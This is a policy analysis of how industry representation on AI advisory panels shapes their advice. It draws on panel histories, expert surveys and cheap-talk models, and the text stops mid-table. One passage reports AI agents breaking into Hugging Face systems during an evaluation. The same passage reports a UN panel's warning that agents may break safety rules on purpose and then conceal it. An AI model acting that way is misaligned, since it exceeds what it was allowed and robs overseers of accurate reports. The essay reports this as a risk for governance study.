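The industry members didn't give up very much, however. It is mainly governments that score whole populations, so a ban would have had little effect on most European companies. Wording such as "consider" and "explore" was also easy to agree to. Pachl, who was responsible with Bonefeld-Dahl for drafting these recommendations, told EUobserver that the part on regulation ended up "rather watered-down". Access Now, a digital rights group with a member on the panel, welcomed the proposed ban but complained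 in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the main aim was to spread AI as fast as possible.

### From weak guidelines to a binding law

The EU then passed the AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024. The Act addresses three of the four uses on Metzinger's list in some form. It bans social scoring, and it bans police from using AI to identify people by their faces or other physical features in real time in public places, except in cases such as preventing a terrorist attack. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, according to Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*. The Act also requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. It does not address the fourth use, autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military uses.

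The expert group deserves some credit for the AI Act, since the Commission built five of the group's seven ethical requirements into its proposal of April 2021. But politicians made the decision to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI before becoming the Commission's president in 2019. When the Commission published its first policy paper on the subject in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Elected officials who already want a strong law can still pass one when the advice is weak, so the strength of the AI Act doesn't show that the advice was good.

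### The United Nations: fewer company members and no power to prescribe

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was one of its two chairs, and its 39 members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. People who worked for or invested in AI companies held about 15% of the seats. Most of the other members were academics, officials and members of civil society groups.

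The UN's advisory body recommended no binding measures for AI companies. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed new UN institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office. The members discussed an international agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. The UN cannot license a company in California, and its member states had shown little interest in giving it that power, so a body with different members would have faced the same limits.

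Governments accepted two of the proposals in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's selection process was unusually open. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, members serve unpaid for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Desmarais (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved the list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

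Seven of the 40 people (18%) listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* work mainly for companies, four of them at the American firms Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another four members founded technology or AI businesses before or alongside their present work, among them Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Counting them would raise the share to 28%. The governments that negotiated the panel's creation disagreed about how much influence they should have over it, but they widely agreed on keeping it independent of big technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* questions whether they achieved this, given the four members from American firms.

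The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe dangers but not recommend laws. It has described them bluntly. According to IISD's summary, the panel's preliminary report in July 2026 warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation at OpenAI. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the panel's gravest concern, which is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and then hide what they did.

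The panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Nobody on the panel worked for OpenAI, but one member worked for Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder, and others worked for its competitors. The panel still described the industry's training methods harshly. But describing a problem commits a company to less than accepting a legal duty to fix it, and the panel's mandate did not require its members to discuss such duties. The brief reviews incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which aviation and medicine already use, but does not recommend that governments require them.

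Disclosure has been the panel's weak point. Members must declare their interests, but *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the preliminary report published no individual declarations. The paper also points out that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but then relied heavily on data from developers and people close to them. Companies can influence advice this way without holding seats. If only developers can run certain tests, even a panel of 40 independent professors would have to use the developers' figures.

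The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, goes even further in separating science from policy. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. About 100 experts, mainly academics, contributed to each of its two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. Company staff commented on drafts but did not control the text. Because its mandate rules out policy recommendations, the report can contain alarming findings about biological weapons or loss of control and still score zero for binding measures, so that score should not be counted as evidence of softness.

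Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies are not independent of each other. If both treat loss of control as a central risk, it might be because the evidence supports that view or because the same influential scientist helped lead both.

### Canada's 30-day task force

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, appointed an AI Strategy Task Force and gave it about a month to help prepare a new national strategy. About half of its nearly 30 members ran, worked for or invested in companies. They included executives from the AI developer Cohere and the Royal Bank of Canada, and Patrick Pichette, an investor and former chief financial officer of Google. Solomon divided the work into eight themes. Most were about research, adoption, investment, skills and infrastructure, and one covered both safety and public trust.

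Civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter that the task force leaned toward industry, gave too little room to human rights expertise and had far too little time. Some of them later organized their own "People's Consultation on AI." The task force did include members who worry about advanced AI, such as Sam Ramadori of LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit research organization. The critics had a stronger case about the themes. Solomon had said months earlier that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and he then set an agenda to match. That agenda would have constrained the task force whoever its members were.

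The members submitted their recommendations individually, so the task force has no joint position to code as binding or voluntary. One advantage of this format is that nobody could force a colleague to delete a sentence by threatening to leave, as happened in Brussels. But it also let the government choose freely among many separate opinions, so a minister could get a convenient answer even without a biased panel.

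### California: academics, a veto and a law

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The same day, he asked academic experts for advice on what to do instead. Three people led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute.

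Academics led the group, but Li and Chayes also had industry ties. Li ran World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Chayes had spent more than two decades at Microsoft. Newsom also knew when he chose Li that she had publicly opposed SB 1047, so it is hard to treat the group's moderation as the natural opinion of professors.

In its June 2025 report, the group favored requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, protecting employees who report dangers, having models independently assessed, and creating a system for reporting harmful incidents. It did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Still, several of its proposals only make sense as legal duties. Whistleblowers, for example, need protection that their employers cannot withdraw.

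Three months later Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require independent audits. The law followed the advice unusually quickly and closely, and the advice may have mattered here because it gave Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, a respectable reason to sign this one. But State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had also written SB 1047 and would probably have introduced a similar bill without the advice.

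By September 2026 Newsom wanted more. An executive order told state officials to consult national experts about placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch". Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the four advisers:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in earlier years and later ran digital strategy at the White House
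- Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, who also sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute

None of the four has a main job at a frontier developer, though Hadfield used to advise OpenAI on policy. They do not appear to have published any recommendations by early December 2026. If they propose binding measures, their independence from industry will be a poor explanation, because the governor's order had already raised those measures for consideration. Hadfield and Nelson both welcomed independent oversight in the announcement of their appointment.

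### Did the panels with fewer company members advise stricter measures?

The table classifies each body's advice by whether it would place legal duties on AI companies. A recommendation is sometimes hard to distinguish from an option.

| Body | Share from companies and investors | Assignment | Measures for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, April 2019 | 44%, or 50% with trade associations | Voluntary ethics guidelines | Voluntary |
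| EU expert group, June 2019 | About the same | Policy and investment advice | Partly binding: scoring ban, disclosure of AI, possible oversight duties |
| UN High-level Advisory Body, 2024 | About 15% | Advice on international governance | None; new UN institutions |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 18% | Science without prescriptions | None |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026 | Very low | Science without recommendations | None |
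| Canadian task force, 2025 | About half | Individual advice on a national strategy | No joint advice |
| California working group, 2025 | One of three leaders | Principles for frontier AI policy | Mostly binding: disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| California advisers, 2026 | None of four, by main job | Advice on verifiers and a shutoff | No advice yet |

Industry's share of seats does not consistently predict whether a body proposes binding measures. Industry held about half the seats in the EU group, which proposed an outright ban, while the UN bodies, where fewer than one member in five came from a company, proposed no duties for companies. For most bodies in the table, what officials asked for predicts the result better than membership does. Bodies asked about science or ethics proposed no binding measures, while those asked what the law should be proposed some.

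Politics explains much of the rest. Newsom rejected a shutdown requirement in 2024, but in 2026 he asked experts to consider one. New advisers did not cause that change, because he made the proposal before he named them. The Hugging Face incident is a likelier cause, since his order mentions it among the events companies should have to report.

The effect of membership is easier to see in a panel's choice of topics. In 2019 the EU group reduced loss of control over AI to a footnote, and in 2026 the UN panel made it the subject of its first brief. Seven years of progress in AI would have changed almost any group's advice. But Dignum, who had threatened to leave the EU group over its passage on long-term risks, co-wrote the July 2026 critique of the UN panel, questioning why catastrophic risk got so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. Bengio and Dignum are both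 professors, but the UN panel would probably have published a different first brief with Dignum as chair.

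## Surveys and interviews: do industry experts see AI risk differently?

A panel's makeup can change its advice through members' opinions only if industry experts and other experts disagree. The available surveys suggest that they differ a good deal on whether to trust companies but only slightly on whether AI will do good. Some company researchers are more worried than academics about the most severe risks.

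### What surveys find when they separate experts by employer

The clearest recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew emailed 7,933 people in the United States who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 answered, a response rate of 12%. About 66% of respondents worked at universities and 21% at companies.

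| Answer | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 17% | 10% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |

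Only the first gap, 21 points on trust in companies, is large. If the respondents were a random sample, each gap in the first three rows would have a margin of error of seven or eight points. The first gap is well outside that margin, but the eight-point gaps are barely distinguishable from zero. The low response rate is a bigger worry, since nobody knows what the other 88% think. In addition, 40% of the respondents were students, whom governments rarely appoint to advisory bodies.

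Gender also predicts the experts' optimism better than employer does. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. On these figures, appointing more women would lower a panel's optimism more than appointing more professors would.

Even the gap on trust has a modest effect on a panel of ordinary size. Take a panel of 13 with nine company experts and four academics, and suppose that their views match the survey's averages. About six of the 13 would have little confidence in companies. With four company experts and nine academics, about seven would. Swapping five seats adds roughly one doubter:

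$$5 \times (0.60 - 0.39) \approx 1$$

One extra doubter hardly matters unless the panel votes and is evenly split. But appointments aren't random, and an official who picks members for their known opinions can make a far bigger difference.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported that 56% of all the experts Pew surveyed worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. They did not publish a breakdown of that figure by employer. Company experts were only a fifth of the sample, so the 56% could in principle include none of them.

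A larger international survey by University College London asked what data companies should be allowed to use to train models, which directly affects their costs. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of respondents working in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more inclined to require the original creator's explicit permission. The industry researchers leaned toward their employers' interests, but three-quarters did not back the most permissive rule.

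Which experts a survey samples can affect the results more than where those experts work. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed people who work on AI and language technology and found that 33% had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. That 23-point difference is almost three times the gap between Pew's university and company respondents. Some of the difference may come from timing or wording, because the public was also more pessimistic in the later survey.

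### Severe risk, and how researchers ask about it

Older surveys found that many AI researchers take extreme outcomes seriously, but their headline results combined respondents from industry and academia. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, and a strong majority wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%.

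The London team instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and more than 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government answered. The team concludes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats are not researchers' main worry. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. But an official could cite either survey as "what experts think" and appoint a panel that reflects that view.

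Interviews give more detail on how company researchers and academics differ. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking whether AI will automate AI research, so that each generation of models helps build a better one. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

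Most of the researchers at frontier developers saw a fairly clear technical path to such automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of the participants who expressed little concern were academics. A panel of professors might therefore worry less about loss of control than a panel of company researchers would. Two academics on the EU expert group similarly had the long-term risks cut from its guidelines.

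The interviewees offered several explanations. Company researchers have watched models improve from the inside, and they said their managers encourage them to discuss these scenarios. An academic who raises them risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one doctoral student put it. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and companies that need investors have reasons to exaggerate what their models will do. Of these explanations, only company researchers' inside view of model progress gives a government reason to think they know something academics don't.

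Experts can also worry about a risk without wanting a law against it. The participants were divided on "red lines", here meaning thresholds that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One frontier researcher thought fixed thresholds would look "pretty silly" later, and another called verifying compliance "a nightmare". Nearly all participants preferred some form of transparency, and their most common proposals included mandatory reporting of progress in automating AI research. A panel of these people might therefore recommend a binding but probably mild measure.

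Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86% of them did not take part. They recruited ten of the 25 participants through referrals and through contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers, which probably brought in people more worried about AI risk than average.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) found a similar reversal when it surveyed specialists in safety and governance about 50 practices that developers of advanced AI might adopt. On average, the 25 respondents from AI companies agreed with the practices significantly more than the 13 academics and the 13 people from civil society. These groups are tiny, and the company respondents, as specialists, were not a cross-section of staff. The survey also asked what developers should do, and a company employee can endorse a practice without wanting a government to enforce it.

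### Chief executives and lobbyists are a different group

The company experts Pew surveyed write papers or speak at conferences. Governments more often appoint chief executives, investors and heads of trade associations, and no published survey seems to report these groups' opinions separately. The main evidence of their views is their public statements, which conflict.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in later polls 70% of American voters agreed with the sentence, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates. On this question, the three executives shared the view of most voters, while many of the Harvard students did not.

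Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm took a very different position the same year, promising money to oppose candidates "who aim to kill America's advanced technological future". The March 2026 PCAST roster included Andreessen but none of the three executives who signed the extinction statement. A count of industry seats would not distinguish Andreessen from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though they may disagree more about safety rules than Amodei and most professors do.

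A public warning does not predict a panel's advice very well either. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both signed the statement, and a year later they joined the homeland security board, which recommended no binding measures. The department had limited powers, so this doesn't prove they were insincere.

Lobbyists and trade associations seem more uniformly opposed to regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Other interviewees thought the largest companies have extra control over what these associations say. The paper also cites press reports that many companies supporting regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

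### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

Wei and colleagues studied how companies might cause regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

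These are the channels of influence that interviewees named most often:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate toward some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
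| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Most of these channels work without a seat on any panel. A company can set the agenda by publishing its own safety policy first, so that officials start from that text, or by briefing officials on which harms deserve attention. The researchers mention industry's overrepresentation on advisory councils only in a footnote and credit the idea to one interviewee at a European think tank. They note that scholars often propose appointed advisory boards as a safeguard against capture. If the interviewees are right about the main channels, removing executives from a panel would leave most of the industry's influence in place.

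The interviewees feared weak regulation far more than the classic form of capture, in which big companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three discussed effects on competition. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

The counts show what informed outsiders believe, which is weak evidence of influence. Each count is the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important, so 15 mentions of agenda-setting don't show how many policies it changed. The interviewer also showed participants a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. No developers took part in the interviews, so none could dispute the accounts. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they could not easily have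 agreed on which policies harm the public interest. Most of them did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

A later study used news stories instead of interviews. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers read 100 stories about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. One of the most common patterns was trying to sway officials by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. This confirms that companies make the argument in public, but people with no industry ties make it too, and the count doesn't show whether it changed any official's decisions.

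### Advisers funded by philanthropy

Philanthropies, like companies, pay for AI expertise in government. Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government.

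Some critics said the network drew attention to distant dangers and away from immediate rules that would constrain companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji objected that it favored licensing, a strict rule that only a few large companies could afford to meet. These two objections don't fit together easily. Politico also described Open Philanthropy as tied to leading AI companies, so a fellow it funded might have both a philanthropic and an industry tie. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

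Horizon replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine told Politico that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, until they could set up their own organization and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

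Even if both replies are accurate, the fellows' views could still be skewed, because a program with no ideological test can attract mostly applicants who share its funders' concerns, just as frontier developers attract people who expect rapid progress. But the reporting documents who paid for the fellows and where they worked, not what they changed. Nobody appears to have compared their advice with that of other staff in similar jobs. Wei and colleagues cite another Politico report, on congressional staff funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft, which also concerns access more than effect.

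Philanthropic money has also paid for some of the research on what experts think. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's survey, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Some donors in the effective altruism movement, a charitable movement, have backed campaigns about existential risk from AI, and some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced how the survey framed its questions about extinction. The interview study of industry influence has a looser link of this kind. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, a research institute whose chief executive at the time, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

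## What formal models say about biased but informed advisers

Since the early 1980s, economists have used models simple enough to solve by hand to study advisers who are well informed but biased. These models can help a government work out how much knowledge makes up for how much bias, and what changes when it consults several people, but they can't be used to measure how biased a particular adviser is.

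### One adviser who knows more and wants something else

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Applied to AI, it runs as follows. The risk from a new kind of AI model is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sees $\theta$ and the government does not. The adviser sends a message, and the government then chooses how strictly to regulate, a number $a$. The government wants strictness to match the risk, while the adviser wants it shifted by an amount $b$, the bias. Their losses are

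$$\text{government: } (a-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{adviser: } (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

Both sides know $b$. The message costs nothing to send and the government can't check it, which is why economists call such messages "cheap talk".

The two sides agree that a higher risk calls for stricter rules and disagree only about how strict they should be. $b$ is positive for an adviser who is more worried than the government and negative for a chief executive who wants looser rules. The same results hold when $b$ is negative, but with the directions reversed.

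Complete honesty fails because a biased adviser gains by exaggerating to a government that believes every report. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favors military intervention and tells the president that the conflict is very serious, rather than saying "I'm an interventionist". Similarly, if the government believed every number it heard, an adviser with $b=0.1$ who saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6. The government can predict this, so it stops taking the numbers at face value.

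A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the adviser says only whether the risk is below or above some border $t$. A government that hears "below" will choose the middle of the lower interval, $t/2$, and one that hears "above" will choose $(t+1)/2$. An adviser who sees a risk exactly at the border wants $t+b$ and must find the two responses equally good, or advisers on one side of the border would have a reason to lie. So $t+b$ has to lie halfway between them:

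$$t+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{t+1}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad t=\frac{1}{2}-2b.$$

With $b=0.1$, the border is 0.3, and the government chooses 0.15 if the adviser says "below" and 0.65 if the adviser says "above". An adviser who sees a risk of 0.25 would like the government to choose 0.35. Truthfully saying "below" leads to a decision 0.20 away from that, and lying leads to one 0.30 away, so the adviser tells the truth. A border at 0.5 would not work, because an adviser who saw 0.45 would do better by saying "above".

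The adviser cannot add a third message. By the same reasoning about borders, each interval must be longer than the one below it by $4b$, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have a total length of at least $0.4+0.8=1.2$, but the scale is only 1 long. With a smaller bias of 0.05, three intervals do fit, with borders at about 0.133 and 0.467. Under the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the bias must be below 0.25 for two messages, since at 0.25 or above nothing the adviser says is believable. It must be below about 0.083 for three messages and below about 0.042 for four.

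Every version of the model also has an outcome in which the adviser says nothing useful and the government ignores the advice. Neither side can escape this outcome by acting alone. If officials never read a panel's reports, its members have no reason to write them carefully, and officials then have no reason to start reading. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people will tend to settle on the most informative outcome, which both sides prefer in this example. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that later work gave the argument some formal support.

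### Trading knowledge against bias

If the government knows only that the risk lies somewhere in an interval of length $L$, its expected squared error is $L^2/12$. Without any advice, $L$ is 1 and the error is about 0.083. With the adviser whose bias is 0.1, the error averages

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}\approx 0.031.$$

So the biased adviser removes well over half of the error. A rival candidate has no bias but knows much less, and can tell only whether the risk is in the lower or upper half of the scale. This adviser reports honestly and reduces the error to about 0.021, so the government should prefer them despite their more limited knowledge.

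The ranking reverses when the bias is smaller. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can send three messages, which cut the error to about 0.016.

| Informed adviser's bias | Believable messages | Government's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.066 | 3 | 0.021, level with the unbiased adviser |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

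A fully informed expert can therefore be less useful than an honest generalist, or much more useful, depending on the size of the expert's bias, $b$. A government cannot easily observe $b$ for an executive at a frontier developer, although a study of grant reviewers measured both knowledge and bias.

An executive with a bias of 0.1 toward looser rules can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The government's expected squared error is 0.0075 if the executive says "above" and about 0.041 if the executive says "below". The government can therefore estimate the risk much more precisely when someone who would rather not be regulated raises an alarm than when the same person offers reassurance.

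Disclosure doesn't remove the problem, because the government in this model already knows the bias exactly. An official can discount an adviser's bias, as ACUS noted, but if the adviser anticipates the discount and writes accordingly, the official never gets the lost detail, no matter how much they know about the adviser's shareholdings.

The adviser would also benefit from being able to make a binding promise to be honest. With a bias of 0.1, such a promise would cut the adviser's expected loss from about 0.041 to 0.01. An executive with real knowledge therefore has a selfish reason to want independent checks on what executives tell the government.

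By the same arithmetic, the government would do better to let this adviser make the decision, because the adviser would always choose $\theta+0.1$, for a squared error of 0.01 instead of 0.031. This result counts against treating advisory status as a safeguard, but it depends on the adviser already knowing everything. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns whatever serves the expert, while one who must persuade somebody else expects the listener to discount self-serving knowledge. In some cases this leads the expert to learn things that are equally useful to both, and asking for advice then works better than handing over the decision.

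Real advisers may also be more forthcoming than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research in which people playing laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than they would if they cared only about their payoff. In the paper's own tests, eight language models acting as advisers mostly reported the true number plus their own bias, so anyone who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. A chief executive with hundreds of millions of dollars in shares has a stronger reason to be strategic than a laboratory volunteer, so these results may not carry over to the people governments appoint.

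### Adding a second adviser

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the model to two advisers in *A model of expertise* (2001). Both know $\theta$ exactly. The first gives advice, the second hears it and responds, and then the government decides.

If both advisers are biased in the same direction, the government gains nothing from consulting the second. Suppose both want looser rules and the first understates the risk a little. The second has no reason to object, because the understatement helps it too. In an example from Krishna and Morgan's 1999 draft, *A Model of Expertise*, the first adviser's bias is 0.025 and the second's is about 0.111. The first adviser alone can send four messages, which leave an expected error of about 0.008. When both speak, the example's equilibrium has four intervals of very unequal length, and the expected error is about 0.025, three times as large. The government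 can avoid this by ignoring the more biased adviser, but it can't do better than that. Before the advisers learn the risk, they and the government would all agree to leave the second adviser out.

Advisers with opposite biases are more useful. If the first exaggerates, the second gains by correcting it, so the first has less reason to exaggerate. Krishna and Morgan found that hearing both always beats hearing one, even if neither would reveal anything alone, unless both are extremists, in which case the government learns nothing. The order also matters, because an extremist who speaks second adds nothing. If the first adviser can rebut the second, the debate can bring out the whole truth.

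On data center construction, most of PCAST's members resemble advisers with the same bias, and a moderate critic would probably add more than another executive. The comparison is limited because, in the model, both advisers know exactly the same facts. A chipmaker and a reactor builder know different things, and a government can learn from both even if they want the same policy.

Keeping advisers apart might help too. Krishna and Morgan point out that the government would surely benefit from a second opinion if neither adviser knew about the other. Canada's task force members submitted their recommendations individually, which is a little closer to this than a committee negotiating a joint text, though they knew who else was advising.

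A biased adviser can also be more candid about some questions than others. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. By the same logic, an executive who dislikes all AI rules equally might answer honestly when asked whether cyberattacks or engineered pathogens are the greater danger. But if rules on one of the two would cost the executive's company even slightly more, the executive could name the other as the greater danger regardless of the evidence.

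### Why paid advocates may search harder

The models so far assume that advisers already know the facts, but in practice somebody has to run the tests and read the papers. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one neutral investigator with two advocates, each of whom looks for evidence on one side. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out a compact version of that model.

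A government can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for tightening, evidence for loosening, both or neither. If an investigation finds both kinds, they cancel out and the rule stays as it is. The government can't write a contract that pays investigators for effort or the quality of evidence, so it can reward them only according to the decision it makes.

Suppose each search takes one unit of effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. A neutral investigator who searches one side has a 40% chance of changing the decision. Searching the other side as well raises that to only 48%, because findings on opposite sides cancel out. To make the second search worthwhile for an extra eight percentage points, the government must pay 12.5 units for a changed decision. The average payment is six units, because the decision changes 48% of the time.

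With two advocates, the government gets both searches for a third of the price. Each advocate earns a reward only if the decision goes their way, which happens with probability $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, so a reward of about 4.2 units is enough to make each of them search. The government expects to pay two units in total, exactly the cost of the effort.

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is about motivating people who wouldn't otherwise make the effort to look for evidence. It is weaker for a professor who wants to know the answer anyway, or for civil servants whose managers can see whether they did the work. It also depends on both sides having something to gain, so it doesn't support a panel where only one side has well-funded advocates. A company profits when a decision goes its way, so it will pay for its own search. People who would benefit from stricter AI rules are numerous and scattered,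 and each gains little, so their side may need public or philanthropic money.

The advocates in this model can't forge or hide evidence, but a frontier developer can keep a worrying test result to itself. Beniers and colleagues discuss older work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which interested parties can hide evidence. In that work, a sophisticated official notices what is missing and infers that it is unfavorable to whoever withheld it. An unsophisticated official learns only what somebody chooses to present, and so benefits from hearing rivals with different goals. A government with few technical staff therefore has the most to gain from appointing advisers with opposing interests.

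Using opposing advisers also takes time. Beniers and colleagues found that it is cheaper to let one side search for information first and then set the other's reward according to what the first found. But this delays the decision unless the advisers search less.

### When a panel votes

Many panels have to agree on one recommendation, which then depends on how they combine their members' views. Suppose nine members prefer strictness levels of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10, and each votes for whichever of two options is closer to their preference.

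The median, the fifth of the nine, is 7. In a majority vote, 7 beats every other level. It beats 6 with the votes of the five members at 7 or above, and it beats 8 with the votes of the six members at 7 or below. Economists call this the median voter theorem.

Now an official appoints three industry members, who prefer 2, 3 and 3. If these members replace the three strictest, the panel becomes 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, and the median falls to 5. If they replace the three least strict, the panel becomes 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, and the median stays at 7. Industry holds a third of the seats in both cases. If a fourth industry member with similar preferences joined and the four replaced the four least strict members, industry would hold 44% of the seats and the median would still be 7.

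The result changes if the panel doesn't decide by majority:

| Panel | Majority vote (median) | Average of all members | Every member must accept each step up |
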